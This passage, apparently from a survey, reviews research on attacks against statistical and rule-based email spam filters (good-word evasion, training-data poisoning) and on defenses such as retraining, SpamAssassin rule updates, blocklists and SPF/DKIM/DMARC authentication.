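That drop measures what a public attack dataset gives an attacker about as directly as any existing result, because the English text stayed the same and only the spam was added. Across the four English sources and two filters, adding the spam archive cut the number of words needed by a factor of 2 to 14. The benefit of publishing the archive was probably smaller, because spam is easy to come by. Lowd and Meek gave their attacker spam for that reason, and a spammer without SpamArchive could have collected some from any neglected mailbox.

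The ranking works because it estimates the filter's own weights. The attacker computes nearly the same ratio of word frequencies as naive Bayes does, but upside down and with public substitutes for both kinds of mail:

$$\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{English})}{P(w\mid \text{archive})} = -\,\text{weight}(w) + \log\frac{P(w\mid \text{English})}{P(w\mid \text{legitimate})} + \log\frac{P(w\mid \text{spam})}{P(w\mid \text{archive})}$$

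The last two terms are the attacker's errors. One is large when ordinary English differs from Hotmail users' legitimate mail, and the other when SpamArchive's spam differs from the spam those users received. Suppose "said" is 20 times as common in newswire as in spam, but only 4 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The attacker will then overestimate the ratio fivefold. Because of such errors, some of the added words won't help, but the list still works if most of its top entries have negative weights. An attacker with the exact training mail and settings would make neither error.

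The results also hint at what spammers were doing in 2004. Random words no longer disguised spam because spammers had overused them. Words chosen by comparison still worked on filters trained on that spring's mail, so few spammers can have been using them heavily against Hotmail. If so, attackers already had the material they needed, but most had not yet thought of the method or had not bothered with it. Attackers were still using the general idea two decades later, when *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) described them inserting text that email filters read but recipients cannot see.

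### What test messages add

An attacker who can see which messages a filter blocks does not need a corpus. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first word by word to match the second, stopping when the filter blocks it. The attacker then tests dictionary words by adding each one alone to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it through is a good word.

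Finding enough good words this way took about 3,100 test messages for naive Bayes and 4,300 for maximum entropy. A longer procedure also ranks the good words by checking which of them can outweigh a given spammy word. It needed more than 60,000 test messages, but it cut the number of added words to 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy.

Public text worked fairly well against naive Bayes without a single test message. Spammers needed 112 added words, compared with 59 when they chose words using the smaller set of tests. Against maximum entropy the gap was much wider, 149 to 20. Comparing word frequencies imitates how naive Bayes computes its weights, but it is a poorer guide to maximum entropy's weights, which training adjusts jointly. The strongest good word in the maximum entropy filter also carried almost five times the weight of the strongest one in naive Bayes. As a result, the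 maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but more vulnerable to attackers who could test it. Retraining it with a heavier penalty on large weights forced attackers to use 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

The companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, comes closer to isolating what the filter's verdicts contribute. Lowd and Meek gave an attacker unlimited queries and varied the starting word list. The attacker had to disguise one particular spam message with as few changes as possible, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those above. Against naive Bayes, an attacker starting from the 1,000 English words most common in the filter's training mail typically needed 34 changes and about 25,000 queries. Starting from 1,000 random English words that the filter knew, the attacker needed 31 changes and about 23,000 queries. Against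 maximum entropy, the median was 12 changes with either list.

Knowing which words were common therefore did not help an attacker who could see the filter's verdicts. But word frequency alone is weak knowledge, and a list ranked by comparing English with spam might save many queries. Lowd and Meek suggest this in the good word paper but did not test it. The medians exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a starting point.

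They prove that queries alone are always enough to find a disguise at most twice as long as the shortest one, provided the filter adds up weights for words present or absent and every change counts equally. The number of queries grows only polynomially with vocabulary size, and the attacker does not need to reconstruct the filter. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method for it is known. In the experiments, the disguises were never more than 1.5 times the minimum length.

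Whether test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming thinks defenders can easily stop such attacks by denying spammers feedback, such as error notices or remote images that reveal when someone opens a message. That advice is sensible for a company mail server but does little for a free mail service, where spammers can open their own accounts.

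Another advantage of small filters is that they can learn words specific to one recipient. Paul Graham, who popularized Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that the best good words are the names of a recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which spammers can't guess. Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on everyone's mail at once, so their results don't refute his argument.

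### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek considered several defenses and rejected most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can search the web for real paragraphs that contain the same words. The filter could occasionally give random verdicts, but an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the random verdicts cause extra mistakes on ordinary mail.

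Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. They split 10,000 recent messages in half, added good words to the spam in one half, and retrained the filters on that half together with the original 500,000 messages, counting each new message several times. Then they attacked the spam in the other half. Before retraining, the best word lists had cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87%, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by 99.9%. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much as they had before any attack, and usually slightly more.

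The attacker in this test did not adapt to the retraining. The good words in both halves came from the same list of 1,000, so the retrained filters were tested on an attack they had been trained on. Lowd and Meek also chose how many times to count the new messages by checking performance on the test data, which slightly inflates the result. They acknowledge that retraining works only if defenders can do it faster than spammers can find new words, which they "assume (and hope!)" is the case. In their companion paper, they leave open whether what an attacker learns about a filter will help against later versions.

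In *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006) tried a similar attack and repair on a far larger scale. They pooled public and private collections into a corpus of about half a million spam messages and as many legitimate ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) report in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* that four filters trained on this corpus reached accuracies of up to 98%. When Webb and colleagues camouflaged the spam with passages from legitimate messages, accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%, despite the large amount of training data.

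They retrained the filters on equal parts normal and camouflaged mail, with every camouflaged message labelled as spam. This made the filters better at classifying camouflaged messages. As in Lowd and Meek's test, the improvement was against the attack used in training, not against a spammer who knew about the retraining and changed the attack. Webb's 2008 dissertation, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information*, describes the two sides as "entrenched in a spam arms race". To escape it, he proposed treating evidence of spam and evidence of legitimacy unequally, and using features other than text, such as links. Pu, Webb and colleagues had already predicted in *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques* (2006) that, as spammers grew more sophisticated, the words in a message would stop identifying it as spam.

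Jorgensen and colleagues repeated the retraining experiment on 36,674 messages from a public 2006 corpus, which they sorted by date and split into 11 batches. They trained on each batch and tested on the next. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam raised the share of spam that logistic regression caught under the heaviest attack by about a third. When they added 30 or more, good words in the test messages began to count against the spammer. But they warn that this works only when new attacks use the same good words as the old ones, and in their experiment all the good words came from a single list.

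### Judging a message in parts

Their own defense was meant to work without any examples of the attack. Instead of scoring a message as a whole, multiple-instance learning divides it into parts and treats the message as legitimate only if every part is:

$$P(\text{legitimate}) = \prod_j P(\text{part } j \text{ is legitimate})$$

If a message's sales pitch has a 5% chance of being legitimate and its padding has a 99% chance, multiplying the two gives just under 5%. The message is still almost certainly spam, and more padding cannot raise the figure above 5%.

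Everything depends on getting the pitch and the padding into different parts. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing messages. The simplest cuts each message in half, on the theory that spammers usually put their padding at the beginning or end. The most successful sorts words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups, according to their frequencies in the training mail. They attacked half of the spam in each test batch, and set each filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were really spam. The share of spam caught was:

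| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Parts: two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Parts: sorted by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Half of the spam carried no extra words, so naive Bayes, which caught 50% of the spam, missed nearly all the messages that did. The added words came from a list of the 1,000 best in the whole corpus, and the attack succeeded even though only about a tenth of them were among the 500 features the filters used.

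Jorgensen and colleagues tested the two-halves version against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker scattered good words through the message, three before and three after every six original words, so that both halves contained plenty of them. The share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%, about as bad as naive Bayes.

Sorting by type of word is immune to that trick, because word position makes no difference. Jorgensen and colleagues also gave it a different, harder test, in which the attacker knew the complete training set and the 500 features, and added every good word among those features to every spam message. This is close to what a spammer would know if a defender published its labelled mail. The three ordinary filters caught less than 6% of spam. The sorted version caught 74%, but almost a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate, and the researchers considered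 all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

Even this attacker only added words. Someone who knew about the sorting would do better to misspell the telltale words in the spammy group, or replace them with synonyms, until no part of the message looked like spam. Jorgensen and colleagues left disguised words out of their study. Replacing words seems more promising for a spammer than misspelling them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which misspelling and similar tricks had limited effects, while adding or substituting words significantly reduced filters' accuracy.

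A more drastic option is to ignore evidence of legitimacy. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spammy words only, the good word attack had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72% of spam, evidently because good words had helped it tell spam from legitimate mail. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the same principle in training by forbidding negative weights, so that nothing a spammer adds can lower a message's spam score. Unlike retraining, this protection holds against an attacker who knows the filter and its best good words, and it needs no examples of the attack. It protects only against additions, so a spammer can still rewrite the pitch.

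### Poisoning the training mail

Another problem with retraining is that spammers write much of the mail that filters train on. By 2006, vendors of rival filters had warned that if users reported padded spam, the filter would learn to treat innocent words as suspicious and start blocking legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence, including a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. In that experiment, adding common English words to spam reduced the share of flagged messages that were really spam from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

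He also tried a new attack that flooded a filter with spam messages, each containing a single nonsense word, to dilute the evidence attached to real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker needed far fewer messages if the aim was instead to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off. They tested the attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and assumed that its owner regularly retrained it on incoming mail. The attack messages contained huge lists of ordinary words. Adding 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000 caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

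The arithmetic of naive Bayes shows why so few attack messages were enough. SpamBayes combines its word scores differently but starts from the same counts. Suppose the training set is half spam, and "agenda" occurs in 50 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of the 5,000 spam messages. Its weight is the natural logarithm of one-tenth, or −2.3. After 101 attack messages containing the word, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its weight is +0.7. The word was good evidence of legitimate mail and is now mild evidence of spam, and the same happens at the same time to thousands of other words that are rare in spam.

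The most effective practical version of the attack again drew on public text, using the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts. It did more damage than a version built from a standard English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, the 1% figure makes the attack sound stealthier than it was. When attack messages were 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

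A smaller attack can block one particular message. A contractor who wanted a customer to miss a competitor's bid could send the customer spam full of words the bid was likely to contain. In a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 300 such emails changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of each target's words.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defenses. The first trained a small filter with and without each new message, and discarded the message if including it caused too many mistakes on other mail. It caught every word-list message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect attacks aimed at a single future message, because they did no visible damage to mail already in hand. The second defense moved the filter's thresholds to suit the shifted scores. It stopped legitimate mail from going into the spam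 folder, but at the 1% level it left almost all spam marked "unsure". They tested neither defense against an attacker trying to defeat it. Someone who knew about the first might spread the word list over many shorter messages, each with too small an effect to be discarded.

The filter's owner correctly labelled the attack messages as spam, so more careful labelling would not have helped. The same weakness affects any defense that learns from material outsiders can submit, including one trained on a public attack collection that accepts contributions. A fixed archive is safe from new contributions but cannot supply the fresh examples that retraining needs. A defender who wants both safety and fresh examples can check each batch of submissions against a private set of trusted mail before training on it. This check should catch broad damage like that from the word lists, but it could still miss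 an attack aimed at a message that has not yet arrived.

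## SpamAssassin rules against twelve years of archived spam

The good word experiments used computer programs in place of real spammers. To learn how real spammers respond once a filter can catch them, researchers have run old and new filters on archives of real spam. They have mostly used SpamAssassin, a free filter whose rules are public. Spammers could therefore read the filter's rules as well as the mail collections that researchers test it on.

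### The public mail collections

Anyone with an email address can collect spam, but few people will publish their legitimate mail. Apache SpamAssassin, the project that develops the filter, offers a corpus of old mail sorted by hand into spam and legitimate messages. Enron-Spam takes its legitimate mail from employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public during a federal investigation, and its spam from other sources. Bruce Guenter's *SPAM Archive* avoids the problem by including only spam. It contains all the spam he has received since early 1998, some of it through bait addresses, and anyone may use it without restriction. He was still adding to it in August 2026.

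The most careful collections came from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which organizes shared tests of search and filtering software. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a public corpus of 39,399 legitimate messages and 52,790 spam messages. Its core is Enron mail, only about 5% of which was spam, so Cormack and Lynam added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005 and altered them to look as if they had reached Enron's server in 2001 and 2002. They searched for traces that would reveal the added messages, such as daylight saving time errors, and removed the few they found.

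To label the mail, they ran several filters and re-examined every message on which a filter disagreed with the current label. In one private mailbox, they found 421 spam messages that the owner's records listed as legitimate. Those errors would have inflated the best filters' apparent false-positive rates more than tenfold.

The TREC test gives a filter one message at a time, in chronological order. The filter returns a verdict and a score, then receives the correct label, which it can learn from before the next message. Twelve groups submitted 44 filters before they saw the public corpus. The holders of three private mail collections, 226,293 messages in all, also ran the filters on their own data. One main measure was the share of spam a filter missed when it wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate mail.

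The TREC evaluation is close to a durability test, except that real users seldom correct their filter after every message, and the spammers had sent all this mail before they could react to the filters being tested. TREC therefore measured how well a filter keeps up with changing mail, but did not measure how well it would work against someone trying to beat it.

The track ran again in 2006 and 2007, and *TREC 2006 Spam Track* (Cormack, 2006) offers more public corpora for download. In his thesis, Lynam (2009) argues that these methods and datasets improved the state of the art. The best method he knew of combined the results of several filters. Lynam helped organize the track, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but the track does show many defenders using published mail.

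### Six releases on one archive

Like a naive Bayes filter, SpamAssassin adds up points for the features it finds in a message, but many of its features are rules that people wrote by hand, such as one that matches common misspellings of "Viagra". The filter usually flags a message that scores more than 5. Between 2002 and 2010 the developers issued 25 versions, adding rules for new techniques and dropping rules that no longer seemed useful.

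*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six SpamAssassin releases on 2,223,353 messages from Guenter's archive, dated from 1998 to February 2010. The tests excluded rules that look up senders on blacklists, because copies of the old blacklists were not always available. For each message, the paper counted the release with the most matching rules as the best.

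Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor for comparison, did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Release 3.2.0, which Guerra and colleagues date to January 2007, was the best ruleset for more than 65% of spam from 2006 but less than 30% of spam from 2007. Older releases remained useful, though. For spam from 2010, the newest release, 3.3.0, was the best match for 60%, release 3.2.0 for more than 15%, and still older releases for the rest. The researchers infer that several generations of spammers are active at any time, some of them still using old bulk-mail software.

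Losing first place is different from failing to catch spam, because a release can match fewer rules than a rival and still flag the message. Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases flagged them. The last row of this table weights the groups by size to estimate each release's detection rate on the whole archive:

| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2.4.3 (2002) | 2.6.4 (2003) | 3.0.0 (2004) | 3.1.0 (2005) | 3.2.0 (2007) | 3.3.0 (2009) |
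|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 3.2.0 on | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught by 3.3.0 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole archive | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

Release 3.2.0 caught nearly everything in the first two groups, which made up about 70% of the spam from 2010. Its text rules were therefore probably still catching about two-thirds of spam three years after they were written, even though 3.2.0 was the best release for only a small share of that year's spam. The 2004 rules aged much worse, missing almost all of the second group, which became the most common kind of spam around the time those rules came out.

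The table also shows that the filter stopped catching some spam it had once caught. The 2002 and 2003 releases caught about a fifth of the third group, and the next three caught almost none of it. Release 3.2.0 caught a third of the last group, and its successor caught none. Most of that last group dates from before 2002, and Guerra and colleagues suppose that some earlier release had caught it well. The developers seem to have written rules only for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. In the 2004 game model, spammers could return to old attacks once the filter stopped catching them. According to Apache SpamAssassin, a volunteer group known as SARE guarded against this by keeping files of retired rules and testing them regularly, so that it could reactivate any that began to match spam again.

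Guerra and colleagues tested no legitimate mail, so the false-positive rate that goes with these percentages is unknown. They also switched off the blacklist rules but kept the usual threshold of 5, so a complete filter would have caught more spam.

### Extinction and co-existence

Pu and Webb studied individual spamming techniques in 2006, using the 2005 release. They tracked how often each of 495 SpamAssassin tests matched spam from month to month, and found three patterns. Some techniques dwindled to almost nothing, which they called extinction. Spammers kept using others although filters could detect them, which they called co-existence. The third pattern, complex, covered tests whose match rates varied a lot or mixed the other two patterns.

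Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from South African mail servers, collected between 2003 and 2007:

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existing | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |
| Number of tests | 495 | 634 |
| Average spam messages per month | 38,889 | 3,385 |

The two studies agree closely on extinction, but this means less than it seems to because Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the curves, and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Irwin and Friedman also used a later version of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the earlier version's 795 tests.

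Their method can misclassify a technique in either direction. A test that matches nothing in the final month cannot count as co-existing, but with 3,385 messages a month, a technique found in one spam message out of 5,000 would be absent from about half of all months by chance. A technique that shrank steadily from 5% of spam to 0.1% would still count as co-existing. The safest conclusion is that both patterns are common.

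Guerra and colleagues compared how common each spamming technique was before and after a SpamAssassin release first targeted it. Malformed Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals from 13% to 1%. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%.

The two lists of examples suggest why some techniques survive. Most of the extinct techniques involve text that bulk-mail software writes and a programmer can change, such as dates, message identifiers and stock phrases about unsubscribing. Five of the ten surviving techniques concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving server. A spammer who sends mail through hijacked home computers may find that harder to disguise.

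### Filters trained on old mail

Learned filters also age, though tests of this can go badly wrong. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, trained a logistic regression filter on one month of a person's mail and tested it on a later month. They measured error as the chance that a random legitimate message looks more like spam than a random spam message. In one mailbox, this error rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% as the training mail aged by ten months. In another, it rose from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% over six or seven months. The second increase is large in relative terms, but the filter still ranked almost every pair correctly.

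In their first attempt, they combined old legitimate mail with new spam, and the filter began rejecting many legitimate messages. It had learned to recognize new messages rather than spam, using clues such as dates, server names and software versions. The problem disappeared once they removed these clues. Anyone who trains a filter on an old public corpus of legitimate mail and new spam risks the same problem. They also found the Enron mail in the TREC corpus unsuitable for studying change over time, because the number of legitimate messages jumped from 2,630 in September 2001 to 10,413 in October, around the time of the company's collapse.

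The filter did much worse when given only the body of each message, and its errors also grew faster as the training mail aged. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers often rewrite what readers see but seldom change how they send it.

In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) covered a much longer period, using only message text and arrival time. He trained a separate classifier on each year of Guenter's archive from 2000 to 2016 and tested each one on the other years. The classifier trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy quickly after 2001, but those trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across the whole period.

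The classifiers' apparent durability may partly be an effect of the test, because they all learned from the same Enron mail. Some of the strongest signs of spam were names of character encodings, which may have been missing from Enron's mail of 2000 and 2001. "Dave" and "Daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail. The classifiers may partly have learned to tell Enron's mail from everyone else's, which would keep working on this test but be little use in anyone else's inbox.

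A classifier trained on all the years did better than those trained on a single year. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda also simulated a spammer who changed messages in successive rounds. When the spammer added words, filters that kept all their earlier training mail did well, whether or not that mail included disguised spam, while filters trained only on the latest batch did poorly. The filters that kept everything also had more training data, which may explain part of their advantage.

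### Did the rules make spammers change?

Guerra and colleagues think spammers notice when a filter detects a technique, and then use it less. The yearly pattern can't establish this, because developers write rules for the spam they see, so a new release would fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer reacted. The before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness. Developers tend to write a rule for a technique when it is unusually common, and its use is then likely to decline anyway.

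Spam was also changing for commercial reasons. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu) analyzed 5.1 million messages from Guenter's archive and found that after 2004 the leading topic shifted from software to sexual products, then to free offers, and eventually to fake account notices.

Some of the timing does not fit well with the explanation that SpamAssassin's rules drove out spammers' techniques. One of the best examples is the use of web formatting codes to disguise words, which Pu and Webb found declining from the end of 2003. Guerra and colleagues traced the first rules against it to release 3.0.0, which came out months later, in September 2004, according to Help Net Security's *Apache Software Foundation Announces the Release of SpamAssassin 3.0* (2004). Spammers may have seen the rules earlier in the project's public code, or they may have been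 reacting to other filters.

The sharp drop for release 3.2.0 is also hard to interpret. Apache SpamAssassin dates the release to 2 May 2007, so spammers sent about a third of that year's mail before it came out. Some of the difference between 2006 and 2007 may also come from Guenter's mail settings. In 2006 one of his bait addresses, which accepted mail for any name at its domain, received a large and growing number of duplicates until he switched it off.

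Guerra and colleagues also noticed release 3.2.0 becoming more effective again in 2010 and suggested that spammers were returning to an old tactic, but a bug may be a better explanation. Apache SpamAssassin warned on 1 January 2010 that a faulty date rule in versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 would match most mail dated 2010 or later. Unless Guerra and colleagues had corrected the rule, it would have given release 3.2.0 an extra match on most of that year's spam. The rule also added up to 3.6 points to the scores of legitimate mail, so the filter became less accurate that day without any action by spammers.

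Following a single rule gives clearer evidence, as SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason did in a blog post, *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005). The rule looked for an unusual format in the marker that separates the parts of a message, and it matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. It entered the public code in May 2004 and a release that September. Its hit rate stayed about level for the first four months, fell a little after the release, and then declined slowly. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam. This is a rare case of a published rule with a known date and false-positive count and a year of later spam to test it on, but Mason chose it to show that very successful rules can last.

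He guessed that spammers were so slow because many used pirated bulk-mail programs and couldn't get updates, and because AOL, then a huge internet provider, was a more attractive target than SpamAssassin.

Another contributor, Loren Wilton, described much faster reactions. In *Rules Project*, a discussion on the project's wiki, Wilton and Mason debated whether to keep rules secret. Wilton reported that a rule posted to the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours, while rules that anyone could read in the software kept working. If so, where a rule was published mattered more than whether it was public. However, Wilton gave no data, and the drop may have occurred because people post rules during bursts of spam that are about to end anyway.

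A case from January 2011 is harder to explain as coincidence. The newsletter *Issue #2* describes a public rule against spam whose links sent readers through Google's page cache. The rule matched 1% to 4% of spam until the pattern disappeared, although the trick still worked. The rule's author suspected that spammers had changed the format of their links to avoid it, but had not found the new version.

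Researchers could measure the harm done by publishing the rules only by testing a similar filter with secret rules on the same mail, which nobody has done. The nearest substitute is an anecdote in Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*. Some filters recognized bulk mail by comparing a fingerprint of each message with fingerprints of known spam, and spammers began adding random text to change the fingerprint. The developers assumed that open-source filters were the target. They later read in a bulk-mail program's documentation that the feature was meant to defeat AOL's secret system. Secrecy may have delayed the spammers, but they had apparently worked out how AOL's system operated by trial and error.

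The strongest evidence that spammers changed slowly comes from Terry Sullivan, a researcher in an internet standards group on spam. ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003) reports his study of about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years. He found long stable periods with occasional shifts, and called the pace "glacial". According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched and reduced the results to two composite measures. One stayed constant and captured 70% of the information, while the other changed and captured 16%. This method could not detect techniques that had no SpamAssassin rule, and the sample was small. The study also ended in 2003, when statistical filters were still new, so it can't show how spammers behaved once those filters were common.

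The developers came to see slow delivery as a bigger problem than the rules being public. According to Apache SpamAssassin's plan for its rules, new rules had to wait for the next software release and missed the period when they worked best. Mason argued that an open-source project couldn't hide its rules and should publish them faster instead. For a time the project generated rules automatically from its spam traps every four hours, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset*. Help Net Security's *Apache SpamAssassin 3.3.0 released* reports that in version 3.3.0 the developers separated the rules from the software and delivered them through an update program that had been optional in the 3.2 series. Sites that used the program had newer rules than those in the frozen releases Guerra and colleagues tested, and probably caught more of the later spam.

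## Email defenses that do not rely on message text

Text rules become less effective partly because spammers can reword a message quickly and at almost no cost. Other defenses rely on things that take more time or money to replace, such as the computer that sent the message, the domain in the sender's address, or the bank that processes the customer's payment.

### Blocklists of sending addresses

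When a computer delivers mail, its IP address (numeric internet address) is visible to the receiving server. Spammers can forge most of a message's header, but this address is hard to fake because the two computers have to exchange replies.

A blocklist is a list of IP addresses that have sent spam. Its operator may add an address that sends mail to a spam trap, a mailbox that no person uses. Mail servers consult the list through DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. If a computer at 192.0.2.7 connects, the receiving server reverses the order of its four numbers and looks up "7.2.0.192" under the blocklist's domain. If DNS returns an entry, the address is on the list. The server can then refuse the message without reading it, or count the listing as one sign of spam among several, as SpamAssassin does.

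To measure how well blocklists worked, Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, registered a domain with no real users, so all its mail was spam. It received more than 10 million messages in 17 months. They checked each sender against eight blocklists as the message arrived. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one list, but the most comprehensive list covered only about half. They didn't measure false positives, though they note that many of the more aggressive lists were known to have a significant number.

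They argue that a spammer can change a message's wording far more easily than the internet provider, address range or group of hijacked computers that sends it. Their data support this for networks, since 20 networks sent more than a third of the spam and most of these were not among the main sources of legitimate mail. Individual addresses were much less stable, and about 85% of them sent the domain fewer than ten messages.

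Many of those addresses belonged to botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one controller. Ramachandran and Feamster had a list of computers infected with Bobax, a worm that spammers used to send mail. Of the 4,693 that spammed the researchers' domain, about three-quarters did so for less than two minutes. These brief senders were on blocklists more often than the typical spam source, although the researchers had expected the lists to miss them. Each computer had probably also spammed other domains, so a list that pooled reports from many domains already included it.

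Pathak, Qian and colleagues (2009), in *Botnet Spam Campaigns Can Be Long Lasting*, similarly found that about 75% of the computers in their sample were already on at least one of five blocklists. They collected the sample by running a fake open relay, a mail server that appears to forward anyone's mail. Computers already on a blocklist have the most to gain from hiding behind a relay, so the share among spammers in general may be lower.

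Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues write in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that blocklists and a campaign to close open relays pushed spammers towards botnets, webmail accounts and hijacked address ranges. But spammers had not given up on relays. In five months, they tried to send 285 million messages through a fake one run by Pathak and colleagues, who took care to keep it off the blocklists.

Moving to botnets was cheap. According to Levchenko and colleagues, access to a thousand hijacked computers cost $5 to $10 if they were in Asia, or about $200 if they were in Western countries. Hijacking address ranges took more skill. A spammer would tell the internet's routing system that a large block of addresses was theirs, send spam from addresses scattered across it, and then withdraw the announcement. Half of these addresses were on none of the eight blocklists. The method accounted for only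 about 1% of the spam Ramachandran and Feamster received, but at times it reached up to 10%.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Blocklists identify computers, but readers judge a message by the name in its From line, which anyone could forge in the original email system. Each message also carries a return address, which servers use for error notices and readers seldom see. Three standards tie a message to a domain, and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains what each one checks.

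With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list in DNS of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks that the connecting computer is on it.

With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that names a domain. The receiving server gets that domain's public key from DNS and uses it to verify the signature.

Neither check examines the From line, so DMARC requires at least one of the domains that passed to match the domain there. The owner of the From domain also publishes a policy to ask receivers to reject failing messages, quarantine them or handle them as usual, and can request reports on mail that uses the domain.

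Suppose a fraudster owns the domain parcel-refunds and sends mail with a bank's domain in the From line. The fraudster can publish a valid SPF list for parcel-refunds and sign the message with that domain's key, so SPF and DKIM both pass. DMARC fails because neither check authenticated the bank's domain. If the bank's policy is to reject, a receiver that follows it will refuse the message.

SPF and DKIM don't require any examples of spam. Their published records describe legitimate senders and don't help a fraudster much, because knowing which servers a bank uses doesn't give anyone control of them. By contrast, someone who learns the word weights of a naive Bayes filter can use them to beat it. In Swire's table, SPF and DKIM records would go in the open-source cell.

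Authentication makes it harder to forge a trusted domain. It shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether anyone wants it. A spammer can register a new domain, such as a lookalike of a trusted one, and set up all three standards correctly. An attacker who steals the password to a real account can also pass authentication by sending mail through the provider's authorized servers. No public figures show how many attackers have switched to these methods.

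### Rules for bulk senders

Adopting these standards was mostly voluntary for years, until the large mail providers made them a condition of delivery. In October 2023, Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced rules for bulk senders and explained that attackers were hiding among legitimate companies with badly configured mail systems. DMARC joined the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track only in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

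Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives the current rules, which since February 2024 have covered anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A sender who reaches that number once counts as a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the domain in the From line. They must also publish a DMARC policy and include one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail.

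Bulk senders must also keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, those limits are 5 and 15 complaints. Google recalculates the rate daily. Bulk senders above 0.3% can't get help with delivery problems until they stay below that limit for seven days in a row.

Enforcement has become stricter. In November 2025 Google began rejecting more mail that breaks the rules, both temporarily and permanently. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for Outlook.com in May 2025 in its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. At first it sent failing messages to the junk folder. According to its support page, it now rejects them.

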